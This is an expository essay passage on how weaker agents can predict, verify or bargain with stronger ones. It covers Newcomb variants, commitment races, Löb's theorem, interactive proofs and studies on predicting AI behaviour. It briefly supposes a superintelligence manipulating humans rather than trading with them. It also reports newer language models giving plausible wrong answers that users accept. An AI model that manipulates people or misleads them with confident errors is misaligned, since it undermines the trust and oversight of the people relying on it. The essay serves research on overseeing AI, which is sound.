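Alon and colleagues told the deeper agent how the mechanism works. In the game with offers, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and pay the receiver enough to stay within the expected range. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The receiver's average reward ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 a round, depending on the settings.

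A smaller gap in rewards doesn't necessarily make the receiver better off. Suppose that without the mechanism the receiver gets 1.4 and the sender 10.6. With it, the sender offers 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 before the receiver starts refusing everything, so the receiver gets 0.7 and the sender 2.3. The sender's reward falls from 7.6 times the receiver's to 3.3 times, but the receiver's reward also falls by half. In the simulations, some settings reduced the receiver's reward by more than half compared with no mechanism.

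The result in the other game is clearer. Without the mechanism, the column player of depth 2 wins 2 a round from the row player of depth 1. With the mechanism, the row player notices that its opponent keeps choosing a column that no model predicts, and switches to the top row. The column player's best reply is then the middle column, and both players get 0.

Alon and colleagues concede that a deeper agent that models its partner well can "predict exactly when" the mechanism will be triggered, and plan around it. The mechanism is part of how the shallower agent makes decisions, so anyone who can simulate that agent can simulate the mechanism too. But a grim trigger only deters a sender who foresees it, so the receiver is better off being predictable, like the car buyer with her fixed limit of £6,500.

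### False alarms and too much depth

A strict test will mistake some random senders for impostors, because random senders sometimes make low or repetitive offers by chance. Suppose the test wrongly rules out a random sender in 5 per cent of rounds. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 rounds would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. The real chance would be lower, because each round's test mostly reuses data from the round before. Still, one false alarm is enough to make the receiver refuse offers worth 0.5 a round on average, and a random sender won't change its behaviour in response.

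Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings. Strict settings did badly against random senders, and no combination was best against every kind of sender. The mechanism can also be triggered when the receiver's expectations about an ordinary opponent are slightly wrong, or when an opponent is more generous than expected. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of fit, which would allow a milder response.

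Reasoning too deeply can produce false suspicion even without such a mechanism. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who doesn't wave back at you in the street. She probably didn't see you. With one more step of reasoning, you might decide she saw you and chose to ignore you, and with another, that she followed you there to upset you.

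In the same game with offers, a receiver of depth 2 benefited from its extra depth against a sender of depth 1. It recognised that the sender was only pretending to be random, and it refused low offers to appear harder to satisfy than it was. Against a truly random sender, it needed five rounds on average to recognise the randomness, while a receiver of depth 0 needed two.

The depth-2 receiver did worst against the simple senders that raise their offers after a refusal. It expects a sender to be either depth 1 or random. A depth-1 sender pretending to be random wouldn't open by offering almost nothing, so the receiver takes the simple senders' low offers as a sign of real randomness and accepts most of them. Because it rarely refuses, it never sees the offers improve and never discovers its mistake. A depth-0 receiver would have refused and done better.

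The deeper agent therefore fails to model the shallower one, even though its model of other agents' beliefs includes a complete model of that kind of sender, because it never considers that its actual opponent might be that simple. Alon and colleagues propose extending their model to a cognitive hierarchy, in which agents consider opponents of every lower depth. This would avoid the mistake. These results come from simulated agents, and the link to paranoia in people is a hypothesis that the researchers want to test with human players.

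### Does extra depth keep paying?

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had simulated agents play rock, paper, scissors against opponents that reasoned one step less deeply. Each agent made a separate prediction at every depth it could manage and gave more weight to the depths whose predictions had recently been right. Agents of depth 1 and 2 clearly beat their opponents. Agents of depth 3 won only narrowly, and those of depth 4 had no advantage over depth 3. In that last pairing, the winner was usually whichever agent learned faster from each round.

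This may be because the game has only three moves, so deeper levels of reasoning soon repeat predictions that shallower ones have already made. De Weerd and colleagues therefore tried a version with five moves, in which each move still loses to exactly one other. Depth 3 again won only narrowly. They found much the same pattern in all four competitive games they tested.

Devaine and colleagues matched agents of depths 0 to 4 in hide-and-seek, which has the same structure as matching pennies. After 512 rounds, the deeper agent was ahead on average in every pairing. A depth-1 agent predicted a depth-0 agent very well, while the depth-0 agent was almost always wrong about its opponent's next move. But the deeper agent gained less as the difference in depth grew. A deep agent has to learn both its opponent's depth and how its opponent updates its beliefs, and the more it has to learn, the less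 accurately it predicts a simple opponent.

The two sets of simulations don't agree completely. De Weerd and colleagues found that an agent did about as well against an opponent that reasoned several steps fewer as against one that reasoned one step fewer. Their agents use a different learning rule, which may explain the difference. Neither study supports the idea that an agent can keep exploiting another more by reasoning more steps.

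Cooperation changes the results more than the choice of learning rule does. In a second game, Devaine and colleagues rewarded the players for making the same choice, although they preferred different ones. The shallower agent predicted its partner well and benefited when that partner reasoned more deeply, but depth beyond 2 brought no further advantage. Two agents of depth 2 coordinated by settling into different mistakes, one believing its partner had depth 0 and the other depth 1. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game*, studied agents that had to invent a way of communicating. Reasoning at depth 1 or 2 could speed this up, but in some cases agents that reasoned less deeply cooperated better.

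These differences may help to explain why people stop so early. When Devaine and colleagues simulated natural selection among their agents, only the deepest reasoners survived pure competition. With enough cooperation and enough rounds to learn, the population settled into a mixture of depths 1 and 2, even though the model did not penalize depth. In *Evolution of a theory of mind* (2024), Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues also found that limited reasoning can flourish under selection if individuals sometimes make reasoning mistakes. They used a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to continue or stop. A mixture of depths 1 and 2 roughly resembles Camerer's estimate for human players, but selection removed every agent of depth 0, whereas about a fifth of people seem to play the guessing game at level 0. The two scales also measure different things, because Devaine's depths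 describe how agents learn about an opponent over many rounds, and players of the guessing game have no chance to learn.

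## What a weaker agent can know about a stronger one without simulating it

An agent gains less from each extra step of reasoning about an opponent than from the step before. In some games, being the better predictor costs an agent money. This can happen when the weaker agent knows one general fact about the stronger one, such as that it always makes the best reply. Decision theorists noticed this in a variant of Newcomb's problem.

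### Newcomb's problem

Nesov's example of a predictor weaker than the person it predicts was a version of Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, the chooser can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a thousand dollars. The opaque box already contains a million dollars if the predictor expected the chooser to take it alone, and is empty otherwise.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that two principles of choice conflict here. By the principle of dominance, the chooser should take both boxes, because that brings an extra 1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. But a chooser who maximises expected utility and treats the choice as evidence of what the predictor did should take one. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box brings 1,000,000p on average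 and taking both brings 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). One box is therefore better whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly above chance.

The chooser must also have plenty of time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls this crucial, because earlier thinking might causally influence the prediction. The paper dismisses a proposal to build a predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision about 0.4 seconds before the person is aware of it.

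A weaker agent can apparently predict some people's choices in Newcomb's problem without simulating them. If your sister has told everyone for years that she would take one box, and she keeps her word, you can predict her choice without copying her brain. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that anything able to predict a person's choice reliably must contain a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of that person, which would cast doubt on whether a weaker agent could be the predictor. The paper's claim may hold for a predictor that has to cope with every possible chooser, including people who decide on a whim, but it seems too strong for a particular chooser like your sister.

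### When the chooser can work out the prediction

Now suppose the chooser has far more computing power than the predictor. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, described this version, which theorists call "agent simulates predictor". The predictor can't run the chooser's decision process, but it can reason as follows:

1. The chooser has time to repeat my whole calculation, so it will know what is in the opaque box.
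2. Once it knows, it will see that taking both boxes brings a thousand dollars more, whether the box is full or empty.
3. So it will take both, and I should leave the box empty.

The chooser leaves with a thousand dollars. A chooser too slow to repeat the calculation might have left with a million.

The predictor's reasoning works only because the chooser wants money. A chooser that cared more about proving the predictor wrong could learn the prediction and do the opposite, as in the diagonal argument. Abstract reasoning could not then produce a correct prediction.

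The predictor reasons from the chooser's design, and it would have filled the box for a chooser built differently. Some people think the chooser has made no mistake, because the puzzle stipulates an empty box and nobody can get a million dollars out of one. This treats the predictor like a rock with "both boxes" painted on it, but the words on a rock would be the same for every chooser.

Vladimir Slepnev formalized the problem in 2011. In a later version, both sides search for proofs, and one has more computing power while the other has stronger axioms. The weaker axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers. The stronger ones are those of ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the chooser will take one box. The chooser looks for a proof that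 some action brings $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

| Predictor | Chooser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | The chooser takes one box and gets a million |
| ZFC, limited search | Peano arithmetic, unlimited search | The chooser takes both boxes and gets a thousand |

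In the first row, the chooser can prove that the predictor will be right, even though it can't repeat the predictor's search. The predictor fills the box only after proving in Peano arithmetic that the chooser takes one box, and ZFC guarantees that such a proof is correct. Conversely, if the chooser takes one box, Peano arithmetic can prove it by listing every step of the chooser's limited search. So the chooser proves that taking one box brings a million, finds no proof that anything brings more, and takes one box.

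The second row is "agent simulates predictor". The predictor's search is limited, so the chooser can repeat it and learn what is in the box. If the box is full, the chooser proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the best result the chooser can prove is $1,000, also from taking both. The chooser therefore takes both in either case. The predictor finds a short proof of all this in ZFC in time.

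The chooser in the second row can't prove that the predictor's axioms are even consistent. It doesn't get the million, though one could argue that it is right to take both boxes, since it has no reason to expect a correct prediction.

### Ways to avoid losing

The simplest remedy would be for the chooser to avoid working out the prediction. A person can decide to stop thinking, but a program that searches for proofs has no step for making that decision, so someone would have to specify which calculations it should avoid.

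A more general remedy is to choose a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what to do after each possible observation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) illustrate this with blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher can predict an agent perfectly from its source code. He has a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. An agent that decides after the release will pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. If the agent instead chooses the best policy beforehand, it will choose to refuse, and the researcher won't release the virus.

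Choosing a policy in this way is part of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. But under UDT, an agent sets aside only what it has observed. The chooser in "agent simulates predictor" has calculated the contents of the box rather than observed them, so it would also have to set aside the results of its own calculations. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this as an unsolved problem.

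Comparing policies is also difficult because it means working out what would happen under policies the agent won't adopt. Suppose a very simple program always outputs Low, which yields 1, while Medium would yield 2 and High 3. It is easy to prove that the program never outputs Medium. Since anything follows from a false assumption, "if it outputs Medium, it gets 3" is provable too. Soares and Fallenstein show that a proof search can therefore wrongly recommend Medium as the program's best option. The search avoids this mistake when applied to itself, because if it proved that it would never adopt some policy, it would immediately adopt that policy, which is a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein still doubt that logical implication is the right way to define what would have happened under other policies.

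*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes choosing the policy early in the calculation. The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves the longer it runs. It chooses a policy using these rough probabilities, then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to what it has learned. When it chooses, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, but it may already know that the predictor responds to its policy. If the predictor has time to follow this early stage, the best policy is to take one box predictably. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure the agent will take one box, the agent can take both boxes nearly 5 per cent of the time and average about 1,000,050 dollars.

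The outcome then depends on when the agent chooses its policy. If it chooses too early, its probabilities are close to nonsense, but if it waits too long, it already knows the prediction. The essay gives no principled way to find the right moment and calls its own method "just a dirty trick".

The method also seems to fail on a puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent sometimes acts at random to learn, and a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments. Crossing on purpose is safe and worthwhile. But even an agent that starts with sensible beliefs eventually finds a proof that it shouldn't cross, and from then on it crosses only during experiments. Choosing the policy earlier only delays finding the proof.

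Experience can achieve what is hard to achieve with these theories. The agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) learn to take one box when they face Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Someone who played every day would soon notice that the opaque box is full on the days they leave the thousand dollars. A stronger agent might similarly learn that it does worse on days when it works out the prediction, though neither could learn this by playing only once.

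### Slepnev's number game

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game of Slepnev's in which being able to predict the other player is a handicap. A human and a program each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The program can simulate the human perfectly and picks the best reply to the human's number.

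If the human writes m, the program's best reply is 10 − m, so she gets whatever she writes, up to 9. If she writes 10, the program gets nothing whatever it writes, so she can't rely on it to write 0. She therefore writes 9, and the program predicts this and writes 1. She can do this without simulating the program or knowing how it works, as long as she knows that it will predict her choice and make the best reply.

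Several commenters in the discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* compare the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One remarks that "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses", because God foresees that you won't swerve. Another points out that the human would do equally well against an ordinary opponent by showing her number and leaving the room. Because the program can predict her choice, she gets the advantage of moving first without having to show anything.

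The prediction needn't be perfect. Suppose the program predicts a 9 with probability p and otherwise writes 5. Writing 9 then gives the human an average of 9p, while writing 5 guarantees her 5, so 9 is better if p is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

One commenter suggested that the program should modify itself to always write 9. Whether this works depends on the human. The table lists the human's payoff and then the program's, first for a human who knows the program's policy and responds to it, then for one who writes 9 regardless.

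| Program's policy | Human who responds | Human who always writes 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the best reply | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
| Always write 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Always write 9 | 1 and 9 | 0 and 0 |

If a fraction q of people respond to the program's policy, the program averages 1 by making the best reply, 5q by always writing 5 and 9q by always writing 9. Always writing 5 does better than making the best reply if more than a fifth of people respond, and always writing 9 does better if more than a ninth do. So the stronger agent can average more than 1 only if it settles on its policy before working out what this human will write, and only if enough humans know the policy. In Slepnev's story, the human has heard only that the program is a powerful predictor. If the program changed its policy without her finding out, she would still write 9 and they would both get nothing.

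The stronger agent must also treat the other side's prediction as something its own policy can affect. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, the blackmailer has already copied the agent's original code, and the agent can still change itself before he decides whether to release the virus. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, treats the copy's behaviour as already settled. If it expects to face the virus anyway, changing itself to refuse would turn a loss of 100 million dollars into a loss of 150 million. It would therefore pay up to 49 million to avoid the change, even though the change would have protected it.

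If both players try to commit first, each may write 9 and get nothing. Theorists call this a commitment race. A player can win it by settling its policy after less thinking than the other, even without acting earlier, so both have a reason to stop thinking too soon.

### When weakness is an advantage

Economists had found a similar advantage two decades earlier. Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989) analysed a repeated game between a player with unlimited ability and one that must use a connected finite automaton. The right inputs can take a connected automaton from any of its states to any other, so an opponent can experiment on it without putting any state permanently out of reach.

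The unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative whichever automaton the weaker player chooses. That strategy is to work out the automaton's rules and then play the best reply forever. But the weaker player can foresee this and choose an automaton whose best reply suits the weaker player. Gilboa and Samet describe this as blackmail. In a repeated version of Slepnev's game, for example, the weaker player could use a one-state automaton that always writes 9. The stronger player would soon recognise it and write 1 from then on.

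In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the advantage disappears. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton down to the payoff the automaton could guarantee itself against the worst opponent. An automaton that plays rock, paper, scissors by fixed rules can't blackmail the stronger player, because the stronger player's best reply is to beat it.

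Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, reaches a more sweeping conclusion, that a superhuman AI can't exist under certain conditions. To count as superhuman, the AI must outperform a representative human in at least one game, never be outperformed in any, and never play a strategy that experts would judge below average. Ismail then makes three assumptions:

- Access: the human can read the AI's source code at any point and take its strategy as given.
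- Rationality: the human makes the best reply to that strategy.
- Freedom of the Mind: the AI can't copy the human's brain or otherwise predict the human's decisions.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows with each turn, but whoever stops gets more than the other. Stopping is better on the last turn, so it is also better on the turn before, and the same reasoning, repeated, implies that the first player should stop on the first turn. In experiments with long versions of the game, people rarely stop that early, and they earn more by continuing.

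Suppose the game has ten turns. In Ismail's version, the first player gets 2 by stopping immediately and can get at most 12. An AI that stops immediately more than three quarters of the time averages less than 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.5, which Ismail counts as below average. So a superhuman AI must continue at least a quarter of the time. But then the human can read its code, stop at the most profitable moment and outperform it, which contradicts the definition.

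The proof assumes a lot about what the human can do. Working out a single Deep Blue move with a pencil would take years, so being able to read a program is different from knowing what it will do. A human who could always work out the AI's strategy would not be the weaker agent in computing power. Access would also stop the AI from winning a chess match in which the players swap colours, because the human could score half the points by using the AI's own strategy. Ismail accepts that a superhuman AI might exist without Access, or if the AI could predict the human. He recommends strict regulation of digital copies of human brains and wide access to AI research.

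The human wins in both Slepnev's number game and Ismail's centipede game, but for opposite reasons. In the number game, the program predicts the human and makes the best reply, and does worse as a result. In the centipede game, the human is the one who makes the best reply, and this time replying helps. Whether it helps to predict the other side therefore depends on the game, and a weaker agent has to know which kind it is in.

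### Proving something about every action

The human in Slepnev's game knew how the program would reply. In a rich domain, Vinge's Principle rules out knowing a stronger agent's exact actions, but a weaker agent may still be able to prove that they all have some property. Suppose an engineer builds a program to control a dam's gates. It compares millions of schedules, and she can't predict which it will choose. But before the program acts, a short piece of code rejects any schedule that would raise the water above five metres. She can prove that the water won't rise above that level, as long as the program can't bypass the check and the code describes the river correctly.

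Vingean reflection is reasoning about a more capable agent without simulating it, usually an agent that the reasoner is designing as its own successor. A difficulty arises when both agents act on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It knows the successor will do only what T proves safe, but to conclude that those actions really are safe, it needs the principle "if T proves a statement, the statement is true".

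The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that, for any statement φ, a theory such as T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. For example, if T could prove that any proof it has of "0 = 1" is reliable, it could prove that 0 = 1. So an agent that relies only on T can't prove in general that its successor's proofs are reliable. It would have to check each action itself, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

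A theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, as ZFC does for Peano arithmetic. The chooser in the first row of the table used this to trust a predictor with far more computing power. But if each agent in a line of successors had to trust the next in this way, their axioms would have to get weaker and weaker. The first agent could start with ten extra axioms, each stating that the theory built from the axioms before it is sound, but each successor would have to drop one, and the tenth would have none left. Researchers have found formal ways around parts of this obstacle, though none that is clearly satisfactory for agents in the real world.

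People are not tied to one set of axioms, and Löb's theorem does not stop engineers from trusting successors of their own programs. They rely on experience as well as proof. A proof adds certainty that covers actions nobody has foreseen, but it requires the agent's design, an accurate description of its surroundings and an exact statement of the property to be proved.

### Learning patterns in long calculations

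A weaker agent may learn what a long calculation tends to produce even without a proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed the theory of logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. For example, if a contract pays one dollar when a certain program answers yes to question 1,000, a price of 50 cents means a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the program outputs yes for nine questions in ten, but the price for each new question stays at 50 cents. A trader who buys one contract every time gains an average of 40 cents per contract, so the total profit grows without limit. By definition, a logical inductor sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price must therefore rise to about 90 cents, even for questions that would take the inductor far too long to settle by running the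 program. If the program outputs yes for every even-numbered question, another trader could exploit prices that ignored this pattern, so the inductor's prices must come to reflect it too.

Critch and Krueger list what a logical inductor can do in theory. It makes well-calibrated predictions about other programs, including other logical inductors, and it has a form of trust in itself. It also comes to trust stronger proof systems as their results turn out to be right, so it can rely on their conclusions without the general proof that Löb's theorem rules out.

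The guarantees hold only in the long run, and Critch and Krueger note that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. The reasoner also learns from cases already settled by proof or by finishing the calculation, and a pattern in easy cases may fail in harder ones. A weaker agent could reasonably use such patterns to predict how a stronger one usually behaves, but a guarantee of being right eventually gives little assurance about a single irreversible decision.

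### Checking an answer you could not have found

A stronger agent can also help the weaker one by supplying evidence it can check. Someone who can't find the factors of 8,051 can easily confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. When the product has 600 digits, a computer can still multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them. The checker doesn't need to trust the other agent or understand how it found the answer. For the same reason, a simple program can check a long mathematical proof by an AI system.

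Some claims have no short answer to check. In an interactive proof, the weaker agent instead tests the claim by asking the stronger one questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the friend is right all twenty times, the man can be almost certain that the colours differ, although he still can't see the difference.

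In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that a checker with modest computing power can verify a wide range of claims by questioning a more powerful prover. The range covers any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if settling it would take an impractically long time. Suppose the claim is that White can force a win at chess within a fixed number of moves. A complete plan would need an answer to every defence, so it could be too long to read. The checker instead turns the claim into a statement about sums and asks the prover about randomly chosen values. A prover who starts with a false claim almost always has to defend a series of simpler false claims, the last of which is simple enough for the checker to test.

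Interactive proofs protect a weaker agent only if it chooses its questions using randomness that the stronger agent can't predict. If the friend could predict the coin, he could pass the test with two red balls, and a stronger agent that could predict the weaker one's questions could deceive it in the same way. The claim being proved must also be exact. "White wins from here" can be turned into sums, but nobody knows how to do that with "this plan will make people's lives better".

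### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between agents that can never communicate, in which each does something for the other because it predicts that the other will do the same. For example, two civilisations might be too far apart to exchange signals, but each could spend 1 unit of effort on something the other values at 3. If both did so, each would gain a net 2 units. Neither can observe whether the other has done its part, so each has to rely on a model of the other.

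A common objection is that humans couldn't model a superintelligence well enough to take part. It might be able to predict humans without being predictable to them, and an agent that completely understands the other side has less reason to trade with it than to manipulate it.

Supporters reply that you don't have to simulate an agent to rely on it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its trained network is too complicated for anyone to follow, but the training process is quite simple. Someone who knows that process can be confident that AlphaZero would never take a bribe to lose a match, because its training rewarded only winning. Similarly, an agent could have a goal of keeping its promises, and others might learn this from its design.

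AlphaZero is an easy case because its makers chose its goal and the rules of chess leave little room for misunderstanding. Nobody has yet built a general agent with a known goal and a design that guarantees the agent will pursue that goal. Someone thinking about a distant civilisation can't inspect an agent's design and can only guess what kinds of agent are likely to exist.

Knowing that an agent wants what you can make isn't enough for trade, because it would also take it for nothing. You also need to know that it gives only if it predicts that you will. In some cases, two agents can establish this about each other by proof, without simulation. In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots that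 tried to simulate each other would never finish, but they can cooperate by using proofs. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate" is itself provable. Löb's theorem, which also prevents an agent from trusting its successor's proofs, then implies that they provably cooperate. The programs don't have to be identical or equally fast, as long as both can search far enough to find the proof.

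People don't have their own source code, let alone that of a distant agent. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this as another open problem, because UDT assumes that an agent can treat the link between its own decisions and others' as a well-defined mathematical question. Humans would have to estimate the link, and it would have to be fairly strong for a trade to be worthwhile. Suppose the distant agent's gift is worth 3 to you, and it gives with probability 0.6 if you give and 0.5 if you don't. If you give, you give up 1 and gain only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average. The trade is worthwhile only if your giving raises the probability by more than 1/3, however likely the other agent is to give in general.

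A stronger agent that could predict you might exploit this threshold with a policy of giving 34 per cent of the time if you give and never if you don't. You would gain 3 × 0.34 − 1 = 0.02 on average, and it would gain 3 − 0.34 = 2.66. As in Slepnev's game, you could respond with your own policy of refusing any trade that leaves you less than half the gains. This would work only if the stronger agent considered your policy when choosing its own, and without contact you could not find out whether it had.

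## How well people and AI systems predict AI behaviour

People can watch an AI system before deciding whether to rely on it, which they cannot do with a distant civilisation. After seeing it make thousands of decisions in one hospital, they would like to know what it will do in another.

### What behaviour reveals

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer about an agent from its behaviour. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model, a set of rules for how each thing in its surroundings depends on the others and on factors the agent can't see. They also assume that it chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to this model. The agent only has to behave as if it had such a model, so nobody needs to find one inside the system.

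The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not the model. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. In that environment, the observer can predict the agent by working out the best decision from the same data. This can fail when the environment changes, because two models can fit everything the observer has seen and still give different predictions about the new situation.

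The preference gap measures how much better one decision looks to the agent than another in the new environment. For decisions d and d*, it is

Δ = E[Y | d] − E[Y | d*],

where Y is utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and E is the expectation under the agent's own model after the change. If Δ is above zero in every model that fits the observations, the agent won't choose d*. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

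In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Some patients already have the blood pressure that a second drug would produce.

| Patients | Share of all patients | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already at that blood pressure | 40% | Half of them | All of them |
| Not at that blood pressure | 60% | A third of them | A third of them |

B looks at least as good as A in both groups. Now suppose every patient takes the second drug. Nothing changes for the first group, so the patients in it whom A would cure make up 20 per cent of all patients, and those whom B would cure make up 40 per cent. Nobody has seen the other 60 per cent at the new blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about them. If it believes that A would cure them all and B none, it expects A to work for 80 per cent of all patients and B for 40 per cent, so B's success rate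 minus A's is −0.4. If it believes the reverse, it expects A to work for 20 per cent and B for 100 per cent, a difference of 0.8. The observer knows only that the difference lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and can't rule out either treatment.

The same calculation shows when the observer could predict the AI's choice. If a share q of patients is already in the new condition, and A and B work for fractions a and b of them, the AI must prefer B when q(b − a) is greater than 1 − q. Even if B works for all of those patients and A for none, they must make up more than half of all patients. An agent is therefore easiest to predict in new conditions that were already common when it was observed. Observing it in several environments also helps, because each can rule out some of the models that fitted the others.

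The observer can predict even less if the change is under-specified, for example if the AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision in any situation, however much behaviour they have recorded. The preference gap could be as low as −1, its lowest possible value. Telling the AI more about the new patients can help. If it learns that 90 per cent of them have the blood pressure in question, the lowest possible gap for B over A among those patients rises to about −0.55, but the observer still can't rule out A or B.

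The assumptions can be weaker, but the lowest gap is then further below zero. If the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the lowest gap in the original example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI has learned its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure shows a patient is well, the lowest gap is −0.64. If nobody knows how the AI's idea relates to the intended one, as with the engineers whose robot may have learned to like red floors, the lowest gap is −1 again.

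A smarter observer would face the same limits, since they come from missing data. But these limits describe the worst case, in which the AI may believe anything about patients it hasn't seen. A real system probably expects a drug to work similarly on similar people, and an observer who knows how its developers trained it may have good reason to think so. The theorem covers only what an observer can establish from behaviour alone.

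### Guessing where a language model will succeed

Most people who use a language model have seen it answer only a few questions and must guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, explain how this can make a better model less useful. For example, suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Someone who tries both may use the first only for arithmetic, where it is always right, and trust the second with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among the subjects, the better model is wrong a third of the time.

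To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't revise their estimates.

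They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT could tell which was which 81 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was right 64 per cent of the time, but it had seen only ten examples, while BERT had trained on more than 18,000. BERT's estimates suggest people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one.

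Vafa and colleagues used these estimates to score how well the performance of eight language models matched people's expectations. A model would score 1 if people were certain of every answer it got right and expected every answer it got wrong. The first column of scores is for someone who uses a model whenever they think it is more likely than not to be right, and the second is for someone who uses it only when they are at least 99 per cent confident.

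| Model | Score at 50% confidence | Score at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranks first among these models when mistakes matter little and last when they matter a lot. When the stakes are low, people are better at predicting the better models. When the stakes are high, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong, and people are slightly more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers than in those of the other models. Still, GPT-4 trails Alpaca by only about 0.01. For every model, people would have given the wrong answers, on average, a more than 60 per cent chance of being right.

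The mistakes are understandable. For example, after Llama-2 correctly answered a question about saving and spending, participants became more confident that it could do a short sum, but it got the sum wrong. A person who could answer the economics question could almost certainly do the sum.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several generations of three families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and asked people how hard the questions were. The models failed more often on questions that people found harder, but they also made mistakes on easy ones, so users couldn't find a level of difficulty below which they could safely stop checking. When they couldn't answer a question, newer models tended to give a plausible wrong answer, where older ones had often avoided answering, and people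 who checked the wrong answers often accepted them.

Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones make far fewer arithmetic mistakes. This makes them easier to predict on average, since someone who always expects a right answer will usually be correct. But people may be no better at telling which answers are wrong.

People can also make these predictions with statistics instead of intuition. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and another group of colleagues rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge or logical reasoning each required. A simple statistical program could use a model's results at each level to predict fairly well which new questions the model would get right, even in unfamiliar tasks. The program contained much less knowledge than the models, but it only had to predict whether a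 model would answer correctly, not what it would answer.

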